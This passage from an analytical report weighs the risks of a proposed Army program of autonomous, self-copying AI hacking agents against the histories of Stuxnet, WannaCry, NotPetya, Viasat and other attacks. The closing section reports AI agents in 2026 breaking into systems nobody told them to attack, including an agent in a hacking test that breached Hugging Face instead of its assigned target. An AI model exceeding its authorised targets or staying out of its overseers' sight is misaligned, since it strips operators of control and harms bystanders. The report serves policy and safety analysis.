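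Symantec's tracing mostly supports Langner. The chains of infection begin at the five organisations in June 2009, a year before the supposed escape. If the attackers released the worm among contractors who might carry it into Natanz, as Langner believes, it was outside the plant from the start. Albright and colleagues considered the wide spread unintentional. But in a passage that D'Ascanio reprinted, they attributed part of it to the design, because the worm had to spread to improve its chances of getting onto the right USB stick.

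A looser version of Sanger's story could still be true. An engineer could have picked up the worm from another computer at Natanz and carried it out on a laptop. The March 2010 version had a new way of spreading, which may be the modification the briefers meant. But then the worm would have escaped because it spread as its makers designed it to, and fixing a bug would not have kept it inside Natanz.

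According to Sanger, Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant and got hedged answers. The engineers may have expected the worm to spread outside the plant, but Obama, who authorised the attacks, apparently did not. Similarly, whoever approved an ECHOTRIBBLE launch might be approving a much wider spread than they realised.

Obama also asked whether to shut the operation down. According to Langner, the attackers had no technical way to call off the attack on controllers the worm had already infected, and they lost all online control when Iran blocked their servers in August. The worm did, however, contain a removal routine, and the attackers could send new code to any computer that contacted their servers. They might therefore have been able to remove the worm from some bystanders' computers, though there is no public sign that they tried.

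### Spread, damage and secrecy

Stuxnet's makers did not contain its copies, but they largely limited the physical damage to the centrifuges they targeted. This is why people can cite it both as proof that cyberweapons spread out of control and as an example of a precision weapon.

Stuxnet's spread still created work for bystanders. Nobody seems to have published a total for the clean-up, but if a technician needed two hours to check and clean each of the 40,000 or so infected computers outside Iran, it took roughly 80,000 hours, or about 40 years for one full-time employee. A factory that found the worm near its controllers would have needed longer, since its engineers would want to rule out tampering. The attack also affected two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The attackers had obtained digital certificates that identified the companies' software as genuine, and the certificate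 provider, Verisign, had to revoke them.

The worm's spread also helped to expose the attack. The 2007 version went unrecognised for years, but the later one reached many more computers and spread in ways that looked suspicious to any antivirus researcher who came across it. Symantec published a comprehensive analysis within about three months of the first report. Langner wonders whether the attackers no longer cared about discovery by then, partly because exposure would show others what a superpower could do, though he concedes that this benefit may have been unintended.

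Once Stuxnet was exposed, other people could study its methods. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) included the view that the worm was a "useful blueprint to future attackers". Langner expected every serious military hacker to copy its techniques, and he counted roughly 30 countries with offensive programmes at the time. He argued that imitators wouldn't need a state's resources if they chose easier targets than a secret enrichment plant. His forecast is hard to check because attackers who learned from Stuxnet would rarely admit it.

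Some of Stuxnet's techniques were known before the worm was discovered. According to Symantec's timeline, other malware was already using one of the software flaws it exploited in 2008, and a magazine published details of another in 2009. Stuxnet's discovery prompted Microsoft to fix both flaws by mid-September 2010. The weaknesses it used in industrial controllers are harder to fix, according to Langner, because they are ordinary features that manufacturers cannot quickly remove.

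### The comparison with ECHOTRIBBLE

Stuxnet's makers fixed its target check in advance and could test it against a plant they knew well. Sanger reported that they first sent in a small program to map the plant's controls, which took months. The United States then tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type, some of which Libya had handed over in 2003, and got it to work after several false starts. Langner thinks the tests must have used real uranium gas. The target check was a written rule, which produces the same result under the same conditions, so engineers could test it on both the right and the wrong equipment.

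An agent that decides for itself what counts as a target has no such rule to test. Its developers can try it on a thousand sample networks and count the mistakes, but the next network may contain something that none of the samples did. The Army could avoid part of this problem if ordinary code enforced the "predefined triggers" in Bot Mutiny's summary and the agent could not reinterpret them. The agent could then choose its own route, but a fixed rule like Stuxnet's check would determine whether the payload ran.

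Even a fixed rule for identifying targets would probably be less reliable elsewhere than it was in Iran. Very few places have centrifuges connected as they were at Natanz, so the worm was unlikely to attack the wrong site. But a military mail server may run the same software as a hospital's. Langner points out that power stations and chemical plants also use standard control systems from a handful of suppliers, so an attack that works on one may work on many.

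This also limits what Stuxnet can show about target checks. If a check passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The relevant trials are the plants with similar equipment that the worm reached. Nobody has published that number, and it may be small. Counting all 100,000 infected computers instead would give a limit of 3 in 100,000, but most of them probably had no industrial controllers attached, so the check could not have failed there. One good result also does not show how often such weapons spare bystanders, and NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, did harm them. Nor can a worm from 2010 show how well an AI agent would choose its targets. Stuxnet is stronger evidence about spread, because one case is enough to show that a well-funded and carefully tested state weapon can end up on tens of thousands of computers that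 its makers had no reason to attack.

Stuxnet's attack was so precise that a change at its target could defeat it, which helps explain why an army might want an agent instead. Langner found that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, and that this alone would have made the first version's attack useless. An agent could adapt to such a change, but only by accepting equipment that did not match the original description. Stuxnet's payload did not run in other factories because their equipment did not match.

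## WannaCry and NotPetya: worms that did wide civilian damage

In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world within seven weeks of each other and did the kind of civilian damage that Stuxnet mostly didn't. Their payloads ran on ordinary office computers, so they could harm almost any organisation they reached. WannaCry led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, and NotPetya halted work at 17 of one shipping company's ports. Both worms used the same exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which had been stolen from the US government.

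### EternalBlue and its leak

The exploit, known as EternalBlue, worked against the part of Windows that shares files across a network and let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Researchers and former officials have attributed it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which has not publicly confirmed this. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), says the NSA kept the exploit to itself for five years. The agency had a reason to, because an exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw. But in the meantime, every Windows user was exposed to anyone else who got hold of the code.

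In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Microsoft had reportedly received a warning and had released a patch for its newer systems in March, but many people had not installed it when WannaCry struck in May. Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, did not get a patch until after the attack.

The October warnings about ECHOTRIBBLE concerned agents that do harm while the Army is using them. EternalBlue, by contrast, did its best-known harm after other people had copied it. Any care the NSA took in its own operations did not protect those later victims, because the thieves and their imitators decided what to attack. Similarly, a target check or an expiry date in a stolen weapon would protect bystanders only if the new owner left it in.

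### WannaCry and the hospitals

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. The United States publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, and Britain and several other allies agreed. North Korea has denied responsibility.

The best record of WannaCry's harm is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), in which Britain's public spending watchdog examined the effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

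NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. The estimate assumes the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first appointments, and it excludes cancelled appointments with family doctors, which nobody counted. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but a delayed diagnosis may do harm that nobody traces to WannaCry.

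Of the 80 NHS trusts that WannaCry disrupted, only 34 had computers locked by the worm. The other 46 were not counted as infected but still reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. A count of infected machines can therefore understate the harm a worm does to civilians. A hospital that found an unknown military program on its network would probably shut down systems too, even if the program was only passing through and was not meant to attack the hospital.

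The infected organisations all ran Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch existed. On 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, and again in April, the NHS's technology body had asked trusts to install it. Hospitals could not update the old Windows software built into equipment such as MRI scanners, and depended on suppliers who, according to NHS officials, often gave poor support. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS's total.

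A security researcher stopped much of the outbreak that same evening by registering a web address that WannaCry's makers had left unregistered. WannaCry tried to contact this address when it arrived on a computer, and if it got an answer, it did not lock the machine. The makers may have meant the check to detect a researcher's laboratory, and they are unlikely to have meant it as a safety device for the public.

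The National Audit Office concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption without this kill-switch. Of the 34 trusts whose devices WannaCry locked, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found another 92 NHS organisations whose systems were contacting the kill-switch's address. Some were probably investigating the worm, but others may have had infections that the kill-switch had made harmless.

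WannaCry is good evidence of what a worm can do to hospitals, but weak evidence of whether a military operator could control one. The NHS was not its specific target, and there is no sign that it had any other specific target. Its makers seem to have been willing to take a ransom from anybody. The attack on civilians appears to have been deliberate, rather than spillover from an attack on something else.

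### NotPetya's way into Ukraine and out again

NotPetya came closer to what worries ECHOTRIBBLE's critics, because a military organisation released it during a conflict with one country. In January 2018 the CIA attributed it to hackers connected to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. The White House publicly blamed the Russian military the following month. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of cyberattacks and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. Russia has denied involvement. The charges remain accusations, but the US Department of Justice's indictment gives the most detailed official account of the attack.

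The attackers used M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, according to Steinberg and colleagues, to send tax information to the government. They broke into the system that distributed the program's updates and altered three of them between April and June 2017. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, they delivered the worm to customers' computers for a little over three hours.

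NotPetya was in effect a wiper disguised as ransomware. It displayed a note demanding $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers could not have restored a victim's files even if the victim had paid. It disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies.

Once on a network, NotPetya looked for other computers and spread to them without further instructions. It used EternalBlue against machines that lacked Microsoft's patch. It could also steal users' credentials from an infected computer and use them to log in to others, so a patched computer was not safe if it shared a network with an unpatched one. A company could follow the advice that protected against WannaCry and still lose machines to NotPetya.

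According to the indictment, the attackers began delivering NotPetya at 12:14 p.m. Moscow time. Two hours and nine minutes later, it infected the first computer at Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania, where it was 7:23 a.m. (2:23 p.m. in Moscow). The attackers were still sending it to Ukrainian businesses at the time.

NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, which ran two hospitals and 60 doctors' offices, through a connection to another organisation's infected network. Heritage Valley lost computer systems for about a week, including those for cardiology, radiology and surgery. Staff had to repeat laboratory work before operations because they could not see the earlier results. A spokeswoman told TribLive that there was no sign anyone had specifically targeted the organisation.

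### Maersk from infection to recovery

The Danish shipping group A.P. Møller-Maersk used M.E.Doc on one computer in Odessa to file Ukrainian tax returns. Steinberg and colleagues traced the company's infection to that machine. At the time, Maersk ran 76 ports and had close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity.

The company's technology executives had warned about outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. Staff had planned a security redesign and secured funding, but nobody carried it out because the work did not count towards the executives' bonuses.

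Within minutes of the infection, computers were failing in Maersk's offices and ports across the world. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. That afternoon the company said on Twitter that its systems were down "across multiple sites and business units", as reported in Fortune's *Shipping Giant Maersk Suffering Global Outage After Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017).

The attack paralysed 17 of the 76 ports Maersk ran. (The Alliance for Securing Democracy says 76 were affected, apparently confusing the two numbers.) Ships arrived with thousands of containers, but the cranes could not load or unload them. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling, and lorry drivers waited at the gates for hours. Maersk also lost its booking system, so employees eventually took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and kept records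 on paper.

Up to 600 people from Maersk and the consulting firm Deloitte worked on the recovery at a time, at an emergency centre in Britain. They found backups for most of the individual servers. But the worm had also destroyed the domain controllers, about 150 servers that determine which users can reach which systems. Maersk had set these up to restore one another and had not planned for losing them all at once.

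One of Maersk's domain controllers survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm could reach it. The local internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its ports took more than a week to return to near-normal operations, and the full recovery took nearly two months.

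### What NotPetya cost

Maersk estimated that the attack cost it between $250 million and $300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). That is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion loss it reported for the third quarter, so most of the loss had other causes. Some of its staff reportedly thought the estimate was too low. The estimated cost, including lost business, works out to between $5,100 and $6,100 for each machine Maersk rebuilt. By comparison, a computer that had merely picked up Stuxnet might have needed a couple of hours of a technician's time.

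Maersk was large enough to absorb this loss. In its *Annual Report 2017* (2018), chief executive Søren Skou reported that revenue had grown by 13% over the year. Some of the people who depended on Maersk may have been less able to absorb their own losses. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers and their companies had lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed, which Maersk's own figure does not include.

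The attack on TNT Express, FedEx's European subsidiary, cost FedEx about $400 million. Estimates for the drug company Merck vary much more. Prosecutors wrote that an unnamed large American drug manufacturer, presumably Merck, spent over $500 million on responding and recovering. Steinberg and colleagues put Merck's losses at $870 million, and HIPAA Journal reported an estimate of $1.3 billion. The higher figures probably include lost sales and other costs besides recovery. The attack also interrupted Merck's production of medical products, including vaccines.

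The most quoted figure for NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Steinberg and colleagues drew heavily on Greenberg's reporting. The White House did not publish a breakdown. Greenberg reported the figure as a minimum, but CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* treated it as an upper limit.

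The estimate of about $10 billion in total damage from NotPetya is hard to check against the losses that companies have disclosed. Merck, FedEx, Maersk and the snack maker Mondelēz, which lost nearly $190 million, together lost roughly $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion, depending on the figure used for Merck. The remaining $8 billion or so would have to come from other victims, including many Ukrainian businesses whose losses never appeared in a public filing. The total could be right, but it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

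Russian companies were among the victims. Steinberg and colleagues, citing Reuters, listed the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom. There is no good public estimate of what the attack cost them. Rosneft said at the time that its oil production had continued.

### Whether the wider damage was intended

Analysts disagree about whether the GRU meant NotPetya to hurt companies around the world. If it did, the worm did not escape its control, and is poor evidence that a more careful army would lose control of an agent. In February 2018 the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which suggests that the attackers did not care where it went. Steinberg and colleagues instead see the harm to foreign companies as a message that anyone who did business in Ukraine would suffer for it. In the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*,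 a senior official, John Demers, accused Russia of "wantonly" causing damage for small tactical gains and out of spite, which could fit either reading.

The indictment contains better evidence than these characterisations. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an identification number, and the attackers' altered updates collected the numbers of M.E.Doc customers. In some cases the attackers looked up which organisations the numbers belonged to. They could therefore have known that foreign companies were among the recipients, and they had the information to exclude some of them. The indictment describes no attempt to do so. It is reasonable to conclude that they at least accepted damage to foreign companies' offices in Ukraine.

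The attackers may not have intended to harm organisations with no business in Ukraine. They spread NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a product made for Ukrainian taxpayers, which suggests that they were aiming mainly at Ukraine. Heritage Valley would not have been on any M.E.Doc customer list, because it caught the worm from somebody else. It is hard to see what Russia gained from disrupting a hospital in Pennsylvania, let alone the Russian oil company Rosneft. WannaCry could infect unrelated computers over the internet, but the indictment describes NotPetya as searching for other computers on the same network. Its makers may have thought that this would keep most of the damage in Ukraine.

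One objection to this more forgiving account is that WannaCry had shown only 46 days earlier how far a worm could spread using EternalBlue, so the GRU officers had every reason to expect NotPetya to spread widely. Another is that prosecutors wrote that NotPetya "was designed to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims". However, their technical description shows only that the worm could spread from one company to others, not that anyone chose those other companies. Prosecutors also allege that two of the charged officers and other members of the group celebrated after the release, but this is weaker evidence because it is unclear how much they knew by then about the damage abroad.

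The attackers most likely wanted to do broad damage in Ukraine, accepted that foreign companies there would suffer, and gave little thought to anyone further away. The worm "spread uncontrolled", as The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* put it, but there is little sign that anyone had tried to control it. NotPetya therefore cannot show how often serious attempts at containment fail. It does suggest that a professional military hacking unit can misjudge how widely the networks it attacks are connected to others, and a more careful unit could make that mistake too.

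### How spread became damage, and how ECHOTRIBBLE compares

NotPetya's payload ran on every machine it could, whereas the Army's documents describe agents that move through a network until they find their target and then neutralise it. The Army also has a self-interested reason to spare the machines along the way, because it wants the agents to stay hidden. An agent that wiped each computer it passed through would be easy to detect and would destroy its own route. Destruction on NotPetya's scale would therefore require a serious malfunction or a very broad definition of the target. A hidden agent could still do serious damage with a single mistake if it hit an important machine. Maersk's loss of about 150 domain controllers delayed its recovery more than the loss of any 150 office PCs would have.

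Probably the most important difference is that neither worm had a narrow target check, whereas the Army plans to use "predefined triggers", a phrase Bot Mutiny took from The Intercept. NotPetya's attackers could have used their list of identification numbers to decide which companies first received the worm, but that would not have protected Heritage Valley, because the copy that infected it came from another victim. To protect bystanders, each copy has to repeat the check on every computer it reaches, and establish whose computer it is as well as what kind.

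The comparison is closest for trusted links, the connections through which a company's offices, suppliers and partners reach each other's computers. One infected Maersk computer in Odessa was enough for NotPetya to reach the company's offices around the world. In the Army's published example, which Stanciuc also described, the software looks for other devices on the same network as the laptop where it starts. That would limit its reach in a home or small office, but Maersk's network covered much of the world, so an agent could have travelled from Ukraine to a port on another continent without leaving it. An adversary's military may use the same contractors and cloud providers as civilian companies, and some of those will be foreign.

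This is less alarming for ECHOTRIBBLE because some of its intended targets are air-gapped, which leaves copies few connections to spread through. An agent might also detect that it had crossed from one organisation's network into another's and withdraw, which NotPetya could not do.

The worms spread too fast for defenders to respond in time. Maersk's staff worked quickly but still needed two hours to disconnect the company's network, and by then NotPetya had done most of its damage. Steinberg and colleagues reported that WannaCry spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour. At that rate, a worm would infect 240,000 machines between daily check-ins.

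ECHOTRIBBLE would almost certainly spread more slowly than WannaCry or NotPetya. An agent that examines each device and builds a copy to suit it needs more time than a worm that repeats one fixed procedure, and an agent trying to stay hidden would avoid bursts of activity. But slower spread is safer only if someone is watching for it. The Army wants its agents to report back as little as possible, and victims would not see their screens go dark, as Maersk staff did before they rushed to unplug machines. An agent that reached ten new machines a day could be on 300 after a month without anyone noticing. That is far fewer than WannaCry infected, but it would still be a serious problem if some of them belonged to a hospital.

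Both worms spread when millions of computers lacked a patch that already existed. An agent that could find its own way into computers would depend less on any one flaw. If it spread out of control, there might be no single patch that would stop it and no web address that a researcher could register to halt it.

### If somebody copied the Army's agents

EternalBlue leaked even though the NSA had strong reasons to protect it. ECHOTRIBBLE would be easier to capture in one respect, because using it means leaving copies on an opponent's computers. The opponent could get a copy without breaking into the Army's systems if it found one before that copy deleted itself. A copy that never completed its task might stay for a long time. Making many copies, each suited to a different device, gives the opponent more chances to capture one and more versions to study.

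A stolen agent might be more useful than a stolen exploit. EternalBlue gave attackers a way into computers, but they still had to write the worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, that used it. ECHOTRIBBLE could already move, copy itself and disable machines, and a thief could try to replace the Army's triggers with others. The thief would also get an AI model if the copy carried its own, as one built for an air-gapped network probably would.

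On the other hand, a captured agent might give attackers less new capability than EternalBlue did. Few outsiders could have found the flaw EternalBlue exploited, which Microsoft did not publicly patch until March 2017, but anyone can already build an agent on a publicly available model. The parts worth stealing would be any undisclosed exploits the agent carried and whatever its makers had learned about staying hidden. The Army could reduce the danger by leaving out exploits for unpatched flaws, but the agents might then be unable to get into well-defended systems, which are presumably the ones the Army most wants to reach.

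## Attacks that reached civilians through shared infrastructure

A hacking operation can harm bystanders even if nothing copies itself and the operators never lose control. Armies, extremist groups and ordinary businesses rent space on the same servers and buy internet access from the same satellite companies, so an attack on one customer can cut off the rest. Hyrum Anderson raised this kind of harm when he asked what path an agent would take and gave the example of a water utility. The US military accidentally disrupted other people's servers in 2008, and an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia cut off tens of thousands of satellite customers in 2022. In 2016, US Cyber Command attacked servers in other countries after its planners worked out which governments they needed to tell.

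*Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025), a review of 74 papers, points out that the victims of a cyberattack can be far from its target, partly because of the growing use of shared platforms. In conventional war, the bystanders at most risk are usually those near the target.

### The forum takedown of 2008

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Use of the Internet*, the CIA and the Saudi government reportedly designed the forum to attract and monitor extremists, and the information they gathered led to arrests before planned attacks took place. But extremists entering Iraq were reportedly also using the forum to pass on plans for attacking US troops.

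The Washington Post revealed in March 2010 that officials from the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the White House's National Security Council had argued over whether to shut the forum down. The CIA objected, according to Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*, but the officials concluded that the danger to troops outweighed the value of the intelligence. A military team then dismantled the site, inadvertently disrupting servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, more than 300 of them by the Post's count.

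The Congressional Research Service did not explain how an attack on one website could do this. The forum may have shared computers or connections with other customers of its hosting companies. The servers' owners and the length of the outage don't seem to be public. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the Post didn't name the forum, and Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, a post on a blog about jihadist media, could only suggest candidates that had gone offline that year.

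Even a long human approval process protects bystanders only if someone in it examines the route the attack will take. Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* described virtually the entire US security apparatus, including the State and Justice departments, as having a part in authorising this operation. But according to the available accounts, officials argued mainly about whether the forum was more useful open or closed. Someone may also have asked what else depended on those servers, but if so, the answer was wrong or officials ignored it.

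The team belonged to the Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations, whose main job was to defend the Defense Department's own networks. Any defensive uses ECHOTRIBBLE might have are therefore not very reassuring, because a unit with a defensive mission can also disrupt civilian servers.

The forum would also have been a hard case for an AI agent. An agent that found it would have seen real plans to attack American soldiers and probably no sign that the CIA had helped set up the site, since the trap depended on hiding that from visitors. Even a very good target check would have identified the site as hostile. The people who knew of the CIA's role were in Washington and Riyadh, and an agent that rarely communicates could not have consulted them.

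### Operation Glowing Symphony

By 2016 the Islamic State was relying on servers in many countries to distribute its propaganda. US Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony to stop the group from using the internet. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, traced the planning through declassified documents that the news site Motherboard and the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group, had obtained.

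Paul Nakasone, then commander of ARCYBER, was in charge of the task force that carried out the operation. The May 2016 orders that set up the task force required it to coordinate with other military units and intelligence agencies, but did not limit where in the world it could attack Islamic State networks.

This was a problem because some of the group's material was on infrastructure in countries allied with the United States. Attacking it without warning could have damaged relations with those governments and disrupted other users. The National Security Council intervened and delayed the operation, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*.

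Cyber Command's planners produced a concept of operations on 12 September. Their progress review in October covered what to consider before approving a technique. By 4 November they had agreed on a plan for notifying others. The released copy is almost entirely blacked out, but contact details for Israel and the Netherlands appear at the bottom of each page. Authorisation came on 8 November, eight weeks after the concept of operations.

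The planners also required updates to Cyber Command every six hours during the attack. Their checklist had separate rules for cases where staff disagreed, the mission changed or another part of the military called for a halt. The Army seems to want far less contact with ECHOTRIBBLE.

HSToday reported that staff later proposed giving coalition partners details of some targets so that they could act themselves. This could also have helped bystanders, because an ally can ask a hosting company in its own country to remove the material, or at least find out who else uses the server.

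U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* recorded that coalition forces had carried out the first phase according to plan. No public reports of serious harm to bystanders seem to have followed. The operation is a useful but not very strong counterexample to the forum takedown, because Cyber Command was assessing its own work and the owner of a small website that went down for an afternoon would probably have blamed the hosting company. Martelle's account of the documents also mentions no estimate of collateral damage, though the redactions could hide one. The notification plan is good evidence that the planners considered allied governments, but weaker evidence that they considered small businesses that shared a server with the Islamic State.

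The checks did not obviously ruin the operation. Martelle cited research by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University, who found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly in November 2016 and did not recover in the following months. The fall could have had other causes, so it shows at most that the operation may have worked despite the checks.

Cyber Command nevertheless found the process restrictive. In a 120-day assessment quoted in C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020), the command wrote that without significant policy changes it was "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS". By 2020 the White House and Congress had streamlined the process, and Major General Dennis Crall, a senior military adviser on cyber policy, said it now defaulted toward action. The Army would therefore probably need less time for an ECHOTRIBBLE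 launch than the planners took in 2016, even if a person approved every target.

### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. US and EU officials believed the attackers wanted to make it harder for Ukraine's government and military to communicate, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. In May 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for the attack.

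According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got into the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems and sent genuine management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. This had the effect of a wiper, although a factory reset could repair the damage. The attack did not spread from modem to modem, and did not need to, because the attackers could command all the modems from the management part of the network.

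The attack had two parts. From about 3 a.m. UTC, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine made it hard for other customers to stay online. While staff were trying to block the traffic, modems began to drop off the network permanently, and large numbers across Europe did so in the 45 minutes after about 4:15 a.m.

Viasat reported that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. If those phrases mean 5,000 and 20,000, the attack cut off four customers outside Ukraine for every one inside it. By 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but that only roughly indicates how many were damaged, because Viasat repaired some modems remotely and distributors may have kept some of the new ones as spares.

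In Germany, about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost remote monitoring. A turbine can keep generating electricity without it, but the operator may have to send someone to check for faults. This served no obvious military purpose, and the turbines seem to have been affected only because they used the same network as the intended victims.

The choice of modems is odd for an attack on government communications. All of them were in one consumer part of the network, and the government customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. The most likely explanation is that Ukrainian officials or soldiers had bought ordinary subscriptions. Viasat sold access wholesale and did not usually deal with the final customers, so the company and an intruder in its network may not have known which modems were at military posts and which were at wind farms.

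However, the attackers could probably have told which country a modem was in. Viasat's staff could see that the malicious traffic came from modems in Ukraine. If the attackers had the same information, they could have spared most customers outside Ukraine. They may have tried and failed, or they may not have cared about disrupting Germany's wind farms.

According to Aerospace America, much of the public knowledge about the attack comes from only three sources: Viasat's report, a university study and one researcher's examination of a damaged modem. Viasat's report may be less reliable on some details because the company had a commercial interest in showing that its satellite and most of its customers were safe. Its count of damaged modems is more credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own losses.

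### Knowledge, approval and duration

| | Forum takedown, 2008 | Glowing Symphony, 2016 | Viasat, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operators knew about shared use | Apparently too little to foresee the disruption | They knew that allied countries hosted some of the servers | They probably knew that the network served other countries |
| Who approved the route | US agencies debated the attack, but may not have examined the route | US military commanders, after the National Security Council intervened | Not public |
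| How long civilians were affected | Not public | No known disruption | Nearly five weeks or more for some customers |

Viasat's network was largely stable again within hours, but customers whose modems no longer worked could not use it. On 30 March, 34 days after the attack, the company was still sending out replacements. Harm to shared infrastructure can last much longer than the attack because the repairs have to happen at each customer's address. Victims can also be hard to find, and Viasat had to work through distributors, who knew which customers had lost service.

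Approval is particularly difficult when a route crosses borders. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, described an order that reportedly governed US special forces hunting al-Qaeda. They could use lethal force in Iraq and Afghanistan without higher approval, but needed the defence secretary's approval in Somalia and the president's in Pakistan or Syria. Chesney asked readers to imagine applying such rules to a computer operation with uncertain effects on servers around the world.

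An agent that chooses its own route would make this harder still. Suppose a commander has authority to attack a network in one country, and the agent finds that the easiest way in is through a rented server in Germany. Taking that route may change which official should have approved the operation. Chesney (2013), in *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, raised the possibility that approval might be automated. To apply the rules itself, the agent would have to determine where each server was and who used it, which is often difficult with rented servers.

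The damage is also hard to estimate in advance if nobody knows the route. Military planners have an established method for estimating the harm from bombs. Romanosky and Goldman noted in a Lawfare essay that this method took a long time to develop, and they called for a similar one for cyber operations. In 2025, Larsson was still recommending that countries require such estimates in their cyber doctrine.

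Planners would also have to agree on what counts as collateral damage. Romanosky and Goldman argued in *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (2017) that unintended effects on data alone can qualify. Larsson wrote that some physical impact is required, though he included the shutdown of critical systems. On a narrow reading of Larsson's definition, a planner could count few or none of the 300 servers disrupted in 2008, even if their owners lost business.

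### What this means for an agent that chooses its own route

The 2008 and 2022 attacks support Anderson's warning that an operation can reach its target and still harm bystanders. But they support his example of the water utility better than his broader question about harm along the path to a target. The Viasat attackers damaged the system they had chosen to attack, and Viasat reported no similar damage to the systems they passed through. The public accounts of the forum takedown don't have enough detail to show whether the harm occurred at the target or along the path. An agent that passed through a civilian server without disabling anything might leave its owner with little more than a security problem to clean up.

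An agent might do better than the people who planned the 2008 operation. If the Army told it to, it could compare many possible routes and choose the one that affected the fewest outsiders.

But much of the information that mattered in these cases was not on the computers under attack. The CIA knew what the forum was for, distributors knew who was using Viasat's modems, and allied governments knew how they would react to an attack on servers in their territory. Human planners could ask some of these people, which took weeks in 2016. An agent that has to stay silent can't ask anyone, so its operators would have to get the answers before launch, and they can do that only for routes they have thought of.

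None of this is evidence about self-replication. The number of modems disabled in 2022 depended on how many the attackers sent commands to, whereas NotPetya's copies spread without further instructions. No operation described here can show how often ECHOTRIBBLE's copies would misjudge what they could safely disable on a shared network. Limits on copying wouldn't solve the problem of shared infrastructure. The German wind farms would have lost their connection even if the attackers' software had been unable to copy itself.

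## AI agents that attacked systems without being told to

In every operation described so far, people chose what to attack, even when the damage spread further than they expected. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept gave four such cases as background to ECHOTRIBBLE, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; the Australian government; RubyGems, a public software library; and the US Education Department.

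These cases are the main evidence for David Krueger's remark that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. But the four cases are not fully independent. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, Australia's prime minister blamed an OpenAI agent for the intrusion there, and outside researchers have linked the other two to OpenAI's agents. All four also began within about two months of each other, so they may reflect one company's training methods more than AI agents in general.

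### The breach of Hugging Face

The most detailed first-hand account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into software supplied with the task and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were told to attack that software, not Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's summary, in which the agents in all four cases acted without a command to attack anything, is therefore not quite right here.

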